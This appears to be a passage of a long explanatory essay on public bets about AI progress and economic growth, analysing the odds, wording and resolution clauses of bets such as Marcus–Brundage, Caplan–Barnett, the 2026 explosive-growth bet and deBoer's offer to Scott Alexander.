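Barnett and Besiroglu were replying to a post that gave more than a 30% chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. But a reader who took the full 2030 bet had to risk $3,000 to win $1,000, so the break-even probability was 3,000 / 4,000, or 75%. The 2026 version was worth taking only if the reader's probability of winning was above 50%, so someone who believed the 30% claim could refuse both bets.

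Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI 30% should give them much more. That is reasonable, but the higher figure could still be below the 75% needed to break even. Suppose a reader gives dangerous AI a 30% chance by 2030, expects at least two milestones to be met first if it comes, and sees a further 35% chance that they are met without it. Her total is 65%, so she should refuse the bet. At the same 65%, Barnett's side of the bet with Helm-Burger had an expected gain of 0.35 × $1,500 − 0.65 × $500 = $200. Barnett thought he would more likely than not lose the 2030 bet and took it because the odds were good, so the two sides could have agreed about every probability.

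The original post also described a scenario in which AI becomes dangerous but the robot and the car might never work. In that scenario, AI is extremely good at software engineering but hardly better than the AI of 2022 at understanding the physical world.

Barnett and Besiroglu could have bet against the claim directly by staking $700 against $300 that AI would not become extremely dangerous by the deadline. Anyone who thought the chance of extremely dangerous AI was above 30% would have expected to gain, ignoring the falling value of money. But Barnett and Besiroglu would have had to define "extremely dangerous", which is probably why they chose benchmarks.

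### What the loss showed about AGI

A reader argued that because Barnett had lost the bet, he should accept the short-timelines claim it was meant to test. Barnett disagreed. Over two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047, and he thought regulation or war could delay that transformation even if the software was impressive.

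How much the loss should change someone's mind depends on what they expected to happen if timelines were long. Suppose a short-timeline forecaster would have given two milestones by 2030 a 95% chance, and a person with Barnett's views 60%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so the loss is weak evidence for short timelines. A skeptic who had thought that only something close to AGI could do competition mathematics might have given them 10%. The ratio would then be 9.5, and the loss should change the skeptic's mind much more. One commenter held roughly this skeptic's view, arguing that an AI that could honestly solve such varied problems would already be close to a general reasoner.

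Results from other forecasters suggest that benchmarks provide some evidence about timelines, but not enough to settle disagreements about them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. It also notes that someone with long timelines can still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly if they doubt that the scores measure progress toward human-level AI.

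In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the pair, apparently Barnett, gave two reasons for the loss. His timelines had been too long, and he had not noticed that he would lose unless progress slowed a lot from its existing trend. Each side can easily avoid the second mistake by plotting past scores on the chosen test, extending the line to the deadline, and reading a random sample of the questions before signing.

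### The Caplan–Barnett exam bet

Barnett took the optimistic side of another bet in January 2023. ChatGPT had just earned a D on Bryan Caplan's labor economics midterm, and Caplan thought that at least 95% of new technologies were grossly overpromised. Under the terms in *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023), Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029 and grade it as if it were a student. The AI gets one attempt at each exam. Barnett wins $500 if it earns an A on at least five, and otherwise Caplan wins $500.

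Caplan writes and grades the exams and has money on the result, so Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok or another economist they both accept. The economist may throw out a flawed or unfairly graded exam and replace it with the most recent earlier one. If Tabarrok excludes more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his $500 back.

GPT-4 came out two months later, and a reader helped Caplan rerun the same midterm. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, when 60 was enough for an A. Its score would have been the fourth-highest in the class. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded a separate attempt and also gave it an A, though not by a huge margin.

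Caplan at first suspected contamination, meaning that GPT-4 had seen the test in its training data, because he had posted the exam and his model answers on his blog. Knowledgeable friends assured him that the training data did not include them, but he checked by giving GPT-4 an exam from a new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reports a score of 74 out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A.

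He wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me", but did not concede, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. His estimate is consistent with the rule that the AI must get an A on at least five of six exams. If the AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, it will fall short about 11% of the time.

Nobody argued about what an A meant, because Caplan had been grading students on the same scale for years. But the terms have gaps. One Bet On It reader asked whether Barnett could train an AI on Caplan's lectures and old midterms, and the terms don't forbid it. They also don't specify whether Barnett, who paid his $500 in advance, would get it back on top of Caplan's $500 if he won. He presumably would, since otherwise he could never come out ahead.

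The bet covers a narrower question than the arguments around it, so it is limited evidence about AGI. Caplan changed his mind about the software and called it an exception to his rule. But several of his readers doubted that passing exams had much to do with useful work.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus is a scientist and writer known for his skepticism of generative AI. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024. They announced a bet on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do eight of ten specified tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

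Brundage's break-even probability is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. For him to have that chance of reaching eight, each task would need to be about 89% likely if the tasks were independent and equally hard. Both men have promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities. The 91% figure therefore holds only if Brundage sees no value in Marcus's choice of charity. If he thought a dollar given there did half as much good as one given to his own choice, his break-even would be 83%.

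A panel of judges will decide, with broad discretion and as many months as it needs. The judges should ask whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. This deals with the dishwashing problem, because AI can get credit for a task that nobody has bothered to have it do, but the judges may have to guess the result of an experiment that nobody has run. The two men must agree on who sits on the panel, and the published terms don't say what happens if they can't.

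By late 2026, the evidence was mixed. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor judged that AI could perhaps do the reading task by the end of 2025, but could not do four of the ten tasks. In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra checked her own forecasts, which partly overlap with these tasks, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 had taken months to finish one Pokémon game, and then Claude Fable finished another in about 50 hours. Cotra still thought AI agents wrote poorly. AI had also settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with proofs that a computer could check. The panel has not ruled on anything, so the middle column below is a judgment based on this evidence and the autumn's mathematical results.

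| Task | Likely status in late 2026 | Wording that could cause a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and answer questions about it | Probably feasible | "Know when to laugh" |
| Do the same for a new novel | Probably done | How few mistakes count as "reliably" |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Doubtful, because of the quality of the writing | Matching the New York Times, with no "obvious" inventions |
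| Learn a new video game in minutes or hours | Close | "Almost any" game, and "the basics" |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | Probably feasible if the AI can look up each case | Whether one invented case in a hundred briefs is a failure |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of code for a non-expert | Feasible, except perhaps for the standard of quality | "Bug-free", and what counts as gluing libraries together |
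| Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize | Not close | "Caliber" |
| Write screenplays that could win an Oscar | Not close | "Caliber" |
| Make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | Arguable | Whether mathematics counts, and how much human help is allowed |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Close or done | Which papers qualify |

Brundage can miss only two tasks. If AI fails at the books and screenplays, it must succeed at all of the other eight for him to win, including the obituaries and the Nobel-level discovery. This makes Marcus the favorite, though Brundage has another year. In early January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, but that forecast is too old to be a good guide to his chances now.

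The discovery task is likely to be the hardest to judge. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a big enough result, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and Claude shared the work with Levent Alpoge. The task allows "little or no human involvement", while the general terms suggest ten person-weeks of effort. A judge could reasonably count those weeks either as preparation or as disqualifying help.

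Marcus and Brundage amended the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. AI now has to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and one that succeeds on 99% would pass 82% of the time. The papers may use only results that are already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or that the AI can reach by reading at most *N* extra pages. The amendment leaves *N* to be announced. Some published proofs may also contain real mistakes, and no system could legitimately convert those.

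### The Metaculus question and the danger of borrowed criteria

A bettor can avoid this drafting by borrowing a definition from a forecasting site. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, Helm-Burger offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, and proposed using the Metaculus question on general AI as the test. A reader complained that the post never explained how the bet would be decided.

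Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus criteria. A single integrated system must do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour conversation test, using text, images and audio, in which human judges ask difficult questions and try to expose it as a machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware;
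- score at least 75% in every MMLU subject and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS at the first attempt.

Because all four conditions must be met, the date depends on the hardest one. If each had an independent 80% chance of being met by a given deadline, the chance of meeting all four would be only 41%. Some of the conditions could also fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence. If more than a quarter of the official answers in one MMLU subject were wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score below the required 75%. In the conversation test, a judge can ask for instructions that a company has trained its AI to refuse to give, and a stiff refusal will reveal that it is a machine, however intelligent it is.

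The question can also resolve without any test, either by a majority vote of its author and two experts he chooses or by a confident, credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria. A company that wants to announce AGI could therefore settle bets on the question.

A bet can also depend on a test that is no longer run. Metaculus's easier question, about "weakly general" AI, refers to the conversation test of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* explains that the contest is no longer held and that the last one, in 2019, had a very different format. Forecasters can still ask whether an AI would have passed a similar test, but they have to agree on what "similar" means. Another Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, didn't allow for a substitute test, and the site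 resolved it as ambiguous.

A question's wording can also change. The web address of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) still contains an older title, about an "artificial general intelligence system" that is "publicly known of". The current title uses "publicly announced". A leak about a secret system would satisfy the old phrase but perhaps not the new one.

Bettors who borrow a question from a forecasting site such as Metaculus should copy its full text and the date into the bet, and state that later edits don't apply. They should also decide what happens if the site closes. If the short-timeline side wins only when Metaculus resolves the question, the skeptic would win by default if the site shut down first.

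### What the terms should cover

The terms need to specify who chooses the AI and when. Scott Alexander's bet on image generators, which he describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, set the prompts and the test date, 1 June 2025, in advance. Either man could get access to the best model of the day, directly or through someone else, and Alexander could decide which model was best. Letting the optimist choose is fair because he is claiming that at least one system can do the task.

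A deadline can apply to the day the AI finishes training, the day of the test or the day someone publishes the result. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders discussed whether they could test new models on the 2024 problems straight away or had to wait for the next contest in July. The bettors should also decide whether a deliberate slowdown cancels the bet. One reader wanted such a clause in the Barnett–Besiroglu bet, and another asked whether it would cover the months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 before releasing it.

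If a bet on what AI can do sets no limit on cost, "can" may mean "can for a billion dollars". Cotra thought AI might already be able to organize a child's birthday party, but only with more setup and computing than anybody would want to pay for. Besiroglu (2025) describes a bet with tighter limits in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. For Besiroglu to win, AI must be able to write number theory papers as good as those in *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without detailed mathematical guidance from anyone and for no more than $100,000 of computing each. The deadline is March 2030. Litt, who took the other side, describes the limit as a cost comparable to that of human experts. A paper that costs $150,000 could meet Litt's limit but not Besiroglu's, so both bettors should sign the same text.

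Bettors can best guard against contamination by using a test that did not exist when the AI was trained. Caplan's new exam worked for this reason, and films, games or research papers released after a fixed date offer the same protection. A rule that bans contaminated results is weaker, because companies rarely publish the training data needed to check for it.

If the result needs judgment, the bettors can choose one of themselves, an outsider or a panel as judge. Litt judges his own bet with Besiroglu, although at 3:1 odds he has more to lose than Besiroglu does. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes a February 2026 statement in which Litt wrote that he now expected to lose. An opponent with that much integrity is as good as a panel and much easier to arrange. For strangers or large stakes, a panel is safer if its question is narrow. Manifold's *Will AI Research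 Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* describes a $1,000 bet in which three judges, chosen beforehand, will read the top 20 AI papers of December 2026 and answer the same written question about each.

Judges need to know what to do when AI meets only part of a criterion. Cotra had predicted that AI probably wouldn't write a mathematics paper fit for a top journal in 2026. AI then found proofs that seemed good enough, but several people told her that it could not explain them well enough to write the paper. She counted the forecast as beaten "in spirit" because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, but someone with $20,000 at stake might have insisted on the exact wording.

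Finally, the terms need a fallback in case nobody runs the test. Without a test, Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* would resolve to its author's probability that existing AI could have succeeded with four months of one engineer's time. He promised not to trade on it. In a private bet, a referee who put that probability at 70% could give 70% of the pot to the short-timeline side. This is fairer than giving the skeptic the whole pot just because nobody ran the test.

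### A model clause

Suppose two people disagree about whether AI will soon learn unfamiliar things as quickly as a person does. Yarrow Bouchard counts this as part of AGI, and Cotra finds video games useful because they show whether an AI improves over several hours of play. Here is a first draft:

> The referee will choose five new games in December 2028. Three people and an AI will play each game for three hours. The short-timeline side wins if the AI gets further than at least two of the people in at least four games.

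A determined opponent could attack almost every phrase.

The draft does not say when the short-timeline side chooses the AI. If it can choose after seeing the games, it can build a separate program for each one. It should have to name a single system before seeing the games, and nobody should change that system afterwards.

"New" would include the ninth game in a series even if the first eight appear throughout the AI's training data, so the referee should exclude sequels and remakes. The referee should also block access to online guides. An AI company might have tested a game before its release, so the terms should exclude any game that company has worked with.

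"Three hours" could mean three hours of real time or three hours of play with the game paused while the AI computes its next move. Allowing pauses would permit almost unlimited computation, while banning pauses would make the bet a test of reaction speed. A reasonable compromise is to allow pauses but limit computing to $200 per game.

"Gets further" means little in a game without levels, so the referee should write down how to score each game before anybody plays. The AI might also refuse to play a violent game. A refusal doesn't show how fast the AI learns, so the referee should replace the game rather than count the refusal as a failure.

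The threshold of four games is too high for the claim. If the AI learns exactly as well as a typical person, it has about a 50% chance of beating the middle player in each game, but only a 19% chance of doing so in four or more. If the threshold were three, that AI would reach it half the time. An AI with an 80% chance in each game would reach it 94% of the time, and one with a 20% chance would reach it 6% of the time.

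The test also costs money. If three people each play five games at three hours a game, that is 45 hours, or $900 at $20 an hour, and the AI could use another $1,000 of computing. That is far too much for a $100 bet. Friends who enjoy the games might play for free, but the bettors should still agree in the terms on who pays for the computing.

The revised clause is longer, but a referee could apply it:

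1. By 1 December 2028, the short-timeline side names one AI system that any member of the public can use. Nobody may alter it or add instructions for a particular game before the test ends.
2. On 15 December, the referee draws five single-player games at random from those first released on Steam since 1 December. The referee redraws any sequel, remake or faulty game, any game that the AI's developer has worked with, and any game that the AI refuses to play.
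3. Before anyone plays, the referee writes a scoring rule for each game. Three adults who play games at least weekly, and who have not seen these ones, then play each game for three hours.
4. The AI plays each game once for three hours, not counting pauses, with no human help, no internet access beyond its connection to the model, and at most $200 of computing. It receives the same picture, sound and controls as the people.
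5. The short-timeline side wins if the AI scores higher than the middle person in at least three games. A tie counts as a failure.
6. The referee publishes recordings of every session. Either side may appeal within 14 days to a named deputy, whose decision is final and who may replace up to two games.
7. If Steam has closed, the referee uses the largest remaining store. If the referee can't act, the deputy takes over. If nobody has completed the test by 31 March 2029, or a government ban has removed the leading systems from public use, both sides take back their stakes.
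8. The loser pays for the computing. Later changes need both signatures.

The first term still excludes a system that a company has not released, however well it performs. A short-timeline bettor who expects the best models to go unreleased should ask for better odds or refuse the bet. Both sides should also run the whole test on a current model before they sign, since they may find that it already passes or that they can't agree on the score.

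## Bets settled by economic statistics

An official statistic costs the bettors nothing, and the agency that publishes it has no stake in the result. A purpose-built test of AI, by contrast, can require a referee, volunteers and thousands of dollars of computing. The writer Freddie deBoer, who in February 2026 offered a bet to be settled by economic statistics, also wanted to avoid arguments about definitions. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes deBoer's complaint that words such as "AGI" have no scientific definition and "let people move the goalposts endlessly."

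Older bets on the economy suggest that official statistics prevent arguments about who won. In 2010 Bryan Caplan and the blogger Mike Shedlock each staked $100 on whether the "official initially reported" US unemployment rate would fall below 8% by June 2015. The rate reached 7.8% in the autumn of 2012, and Shedlock agreed that it had fallen below 8%, according to Econlib (2012). Because the bet depended on the first published figure, later revisions didn't matter. Caplan also staked $1 against $10 from Tyler Cowen that unemployment would fall below 5% within twenty years. He won with almost 18 years to spare when the rate fell from 5.0% to 4.9%, according to Econlib (2016).

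Those bettors disagreed about unemployment itself, but people who bet on a statistic because they disagree about AI are using it as a proxy, which can mislead them. AI may arrive but take years to change the economy, or change it in ways the statistic doesn't capture. Something else, such as a recession, may also move the statistic first.

### The clauses of the August 2026 growth bet

In August 2026 William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet a total of $60,000 that the US would see explosive growth by the end of 2033, against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the fast-growth side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest level in any quarter that ended at least a year earlier. Almost every other clause is meant to prevent a particular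 dispute.

The bettors named a single quarterly series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), so nobody can switch to a more favorable measure of output later. They also compare levels at least a year apart, so one quarter of fast growth can't win the bet. This matters because the BEA's headline growth figures are annualized, which makes a single quarter of 3.6% growth appear as about 15%.

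Suppose GDP per person falls from 100 to 90 in a recession and a year later stands at 104. It has grown by 15.6% in a year, but under the peak rule the fast-growth side doesn't win, because GDP per person is only 4% above its old peak. The rule also makes a real growth explosion harder to show after a recession, since GDP per person would have to rise by 28%, from 90 to 115.

The bettors will divide GDP by the number of humans, even if official statistics start to include AI systems in the population. Suppose AI doubles output and statisticians count one AI "person" for every human. Official GDP per person wouldn't change, although GDP per human would have doubled. Even with this clause, a disaster could let the fast-growth side win. If it killed a quarter of the population and cut output by only 10%, GDP per person would rise by 20%.

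**Close calls and revisions.** The BEA publishes three estimates for each quarter over about three months, and revises them again in later years. The bet normally settles as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter. But if growth above the peak is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors use the third estimate. So a first estimate of 15.1% doesn't win if the third is 14.8%, but a first estimate of 15.7% settles the bet, and the winners keep their money even if the BEA later cuts it to 14%.

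Real GDP is already adjusted for inflation, but the payments need their own adjustment. The bettors index them to US consumer prices so that the loser doesn't pay in dollars that have lost value. If prices rise by 3% a year for seven years, Moll's $40,000 becomes about $49,200.

If the BEA abandons the series or the result is ambiguous, a neutral third party decides. The bettors haven't named this person, so they would have to choose one while already arguing about who had won, which would make it harder to agree.

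The payment clause is also slightly ambiguous. If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to "a charity he chooses" that works on AI safety or similar risks, and "he" could mean either man.

### Why a believer in AGI might decline

At odds of 4:1, the fast-growth side breaks even if it has a 20% chance of winning. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in time, and thinks that if it does, there is a 30% chance of 15% growth before the deadline. If such growth is impossible without AGI, her chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. With MacAskill's stake, she would expect to lose $2,500 (0.15 × $40,000 − 0.85 × $10,000). She should therefore decline the bet or even take Moll's side, although she believes in AGI about as strongly as most short-timeline forecasters do.

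The table shows how confident forecasters must be that growth will follow AGI.

| Chance of AGI in time | Chance of 15% growth by the deadline, given AGI, needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 30% | 67% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 90% | 22% |

The "in time" condition is strict because the last comparison is between output in the final quarter of 2033 and output from no later than the final quarter of 2032. If AGI arrived in July 2033, it would have about six months to produce most of a 15% rise.

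Scott Alexander's forecasts in *My AI Opinions* for AGI and the diffusion gap that follows it give a realistic example. If you interpolate linearly between his estimates and treat the two forecasts as independent, there is about a 14% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2033. Even that much automation might not add 15% to GDP in a single year. On those figures, he should refuse to bet on explosive growth at 4:1, although he gives AGI nearly an even chance by then.

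The threshold also excludes growth that most people would call extraordinary. If US GDP per person grew by 10% a year from 2029 to 2033, it would rise 61% in five years, and the side betting on fast growth would still lose.

A win for Moll would therefore give onlookers little evidence about AGI. The forecaster above gives that result an 85% chance, and a skeptic who gives explosive growth a one-in-a-thousand chance gives it 99.9%, so the likelihood ratio is less than 1.2. A win for MacAskill would be much stronger evidence, because the forecaster gives it a 15% chance, which is 150 times the skeptic's 0.1%.

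The growth bet has one advantage over a bet on AGI itself. It pays the winners when the economy has grown by about 15%, before growth makes everyone enormously rich. If a dollar's value to someone is inversely proportional to their income, a dollar paid then is worth about as much to the average person as 87 cents today, so the break-even probability rises only from 20% to about 22%.

### Why faster technology might not raise measured growth

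Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by how much people spend on it. Suppose AI doubles the output of software and entertainment every year, while everything else grows by 2%. If people spend 10% of their money on software and entertainment, total growth is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 2%, or 11.8%. But as these goods become cheap and people tire of having more, their share of spending may fall to 2%. Growth is then about 4%, although the technology is improving as fast as before.

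Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, takes this reasoning much further. He imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. As food becomes more plentiful, people value extra food less and spend a rising share of their money on music, so measured growth gradually falls from 5% toward 1%. Yet people have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well, so banning string quartets would have kept measured growth higher while leaving people worse off.

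In a more extreme model, each good in turn becomes free and unlimited, but measured growth never speeds up because people keep shifting their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can download as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books. If AI invents new goods quickly enough, the same could happen across the whole economy.

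The string-quartet problem arises because people want different things as they get richer, so better record-keeping wouldn't solve it. A single growth figure then depends on the order in which new goods appear, and it may not track how well off people are. Statisticians also undercount free software and miss home-cooked meals, but Trammell regards those as measurement errors that better surveys could in principle correct.

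Trammell doesn't conclude that growth will stay low, and he finds one argument for fast growth powerful. If robots can do all work, including building more robots, the annual growth rate of the robot population is the share of output that goes into new robots multiplied by the number of copies a robot could build in a year. If that share is a quarter and a robot could build two copies a year, the population grows by 50% annually, and better technology raises the rate further.

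Trammell's rough odds reflect both arguments. He gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, will permanently keep GDP growth from exceeding ten times today's rate. In the remaining two-thirds, where machines automate everything, he gives a one-in-four chance that growth will still peak at or below that level. Together, these give an even chance (1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3) that growth will never exceed ten times today's rate. If growth is normally about 2% a year, that level is 20%, not far above the 15% in the growth bet. So someone who shared Trammell's views would give only slightly better than even odds that growth would ever pass 15%, or a little over 75% if they were also certain of full automation. Both figures would be lower for 2033, because Trammell finds it plausible that slow adoption and regulation will hold growth back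 for two or three decades.

This is a strong reason for short-timeline forecasters to want better odds than 4:1, but it doesn't make the bet pointless. Trammell tentatively allows that GDP growth may be a decent measure of how fast the world *feels* to be changing, and many arguments about AI are really about that.

### Replacing the official figure

Bettors can have somebody correct gaps in a statistic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms of their bet. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, world output was plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation. Karnofsky breaks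 even if his chance of winning is 1,000 / 6,000, or about 17%.

The bet is about what the world produces "conceptually, as opposed to officially," so if AI systems were building vast structures in space for their own purposes, Caplan would count them even if no government did. He judges the bet himself, and Karnofsky only needs to persuade him that the result is plausible. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated, the payment is cancelled, but one of three backup judges, whom Caplan has already ranked, will still declare a winner. Naming judges in advance avoids the growth bettors' problem of choosing an arbiter in the middle of a dispute.

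Karnofsky's condition also allows more gradual growth than a threshold for a single year. Output must grow by an average of 7.2% a year to quadruple in twenty years. If it grew by 3% a year until 2034 and by about 11.5% a year after that, he would win without growth reaching 15% in any year. By his reading of the historical data, his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period.

Caplan can correct the statistics by adding factories they leave out, but if Trammell is right, there may be no single true figure for him to estimate once people's spending has moved to entirely new goods. Karnofsky wants the "famine" half of the bet to cover AI disasters, but the terms don't require AI to be the cause. He would also win if a nuclear war halved world output, though there might be no one able to pay him.

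Energy use is another possible measure, since machines need power whether or not anybody sells what they make. In Matthew Barnett's bet with Ted Sanders, which Bet On It reprints, Barnett wins if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by 2043. Accepting either measure helps the side predicting change, because Barnett could still win if AI transformed industry but barely moved GDP.

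Bettors may also find more disagreement about energy. In the comments on *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025), the forum user Thomas Kwa gave a more than 25% chance that energy use will jump by 25% in some year before 2035. He reported that the median AI expert gave 30%, while the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptional record) gave less than 1%. Vasco Grilo offered to bet $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000, so Kwa would break even on average if the chance were 25%. Kwa thought the bet was in his favor but declined, partly because he expected financial markets to offer better odds on something so unlikely. He added that a few hundred dollars was enough to start a good discussion.

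### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

Freddie deBoer, who had grown tired of arguing about AI, offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000, apparently at even odds, that the US economy would remain basically normal for three years. He defined "normal" with 17 conditions, all of which must be true on 14 February 2029 for him to win. In the post proposing the bet, *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, he demands evidence of what AI does now and says he won't take predictions seriously.

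The conditions sound almost impossible to fail. The table lists eight of them, with the chance traders gave each one in *Will the US economy still be "normal"* on the play-money site Manifold. The other nine cover inflation, company profits, wages, inequality and similar matters.

| Condition | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| Unemployment is no higher than 18% | 89% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25–54 are working or looking for work | 87% |
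| The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has neither fallen by more than 60% nor risen by more than 225% | 87% |
| Real GDP has neither fallen by more than 30% nor risen by more than 35% | 86% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers has fallen by no more than 45% | 85% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Labor productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year and 20% in total | 78% |
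| No occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |

DeBoer loses if even one condition fails. If the 17 conditions were independent and each had a 97% chance of holding, all of them would hold only 60% of the time. With the market's prices instead of 97%, the chance would be 8%. But the conditions are far from independent, because a single crash or boom would break several of them together. At the other extreme, if the other conditions failed only when some occupation also lost half its jobs, the chance would be 71%, the market's price for the least likely condition. A separate Manifold market, *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, put the chance that all 17 hold at 60%, and Kling also gave deBoer about 60%. At even odds, a 60% chance would earn deBoer an average of $1,000 on a $5,000 stake, much less than his generous limits suggest.

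One trader disagreed with these prices and thought that no condition, except perhaps the one on occupations, had more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. Play-money traders also have little reason to correct the price of a very unlikely event three years away.

The condition on occupations could decide the bet, but its meaning is unclear because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorts jobs into both 23 major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations. Suppose each category has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half its jobs in three years, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does is then about 2% with the 23 groups and 55% with 800 occupations. A Manifold user pointed to interpreters and translators as an occupation that today's AI could already threaten. Kling warned against losing the bet because a tiny category shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. A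 minimum size of a million jobs would prevent this.

Under the bet's terms, deBoer could lose because AI had replaced most translators, even if other jobs were unaffected. He could also win even if, over three years, unemployment rose to 17% and a third of business and professional jobs disappeared. Neither result would reflect what the two writers disagree about.

### Alexander's counter-offer

Alexander replied that his median date for AGI was the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few more years. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes his counter-offer: "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." The bet was still unsettled on 18 February 2026, according to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with deBoer, *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). DeBoer saw the longer deadline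 as a retreat from an extravagant prediction to a safer one.

That criticism would be fair to someone who had predicted mass unemployment by 2029. In the interview, deBoer applied it to predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that job losses were imminent. Alexander's own forecast gave him no reason to accept the original deadline, so his refusal is weak evidence about his sincerity.

But "the same bet for 2036" would be easier for deBoer to lose, because the growth limits would cover ten years instead of three. Growth of 35% over three years is 10.5% a year, which would astonish economists, while over ten years it is only 3.0% a year. The change matters even more for productivity, where a limit of 20% over ten years allows 1.8% growth a year. TBPN Digest gives average productivity growth of 1.4% for the past decade and 2.7% for 2025, so deBoer could lose in 2036 because of a modest improvement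 in an ordinary economy. To keep the original annual rates, the ten-year limits would have to be about 172% for GDP and 84% for productivity. Anyone who extends the deadline of a bet on statistics needs to recalculate every threshold.

DeBoer had trouble setting thresholds even for a three-year bet. In a comment under Kling's post, he apparently defended the 18% threshold for unemployment by noting that the rate had reached 15% five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. He wanted thresholds that the economy would cross if AI's champions were right, but not because of another pandemic. A reader suggested excluding catastrophes that AI didn't mainly cause. That would protect deBoer, but somebody would have to judge what had caused a crash, and he had chosen official statistics to avoid that kind of argument.

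### When a recession decides the bet

David Manheim, a superforecaster, agreed to a simpler bet with Grilo on 19 May 2025. If US unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027, Grilo will give $2,000 to an organization of Manheim's choice. Otherwise, Manheim will give $1,000 to one of Grilo's choice. Manheim breaks even on average if the chance of unemployment above that threshold is one in three. Unemployment was 4.6% in November 2025, its highest level for four years, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be the US civilian unemployment rate (U3) for September 2026?* (2025).

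Grilo has offered bets of up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or what they supposedly imply, and he meant this as another such bet. Manheim took the other side partly because he expected AI to progress quickly, but also because he was pessimistic about US economic policy and thought a recession was becoming more likely. In his view, the success of AI companies was hiding an otherwise stalled economy. He thought AI would probably displace workers if those companies kept doing well, and that otherwise the stock market would crash and the wider economy could suffer badly. He could therefore win the bet even if AI fell short of expectations.

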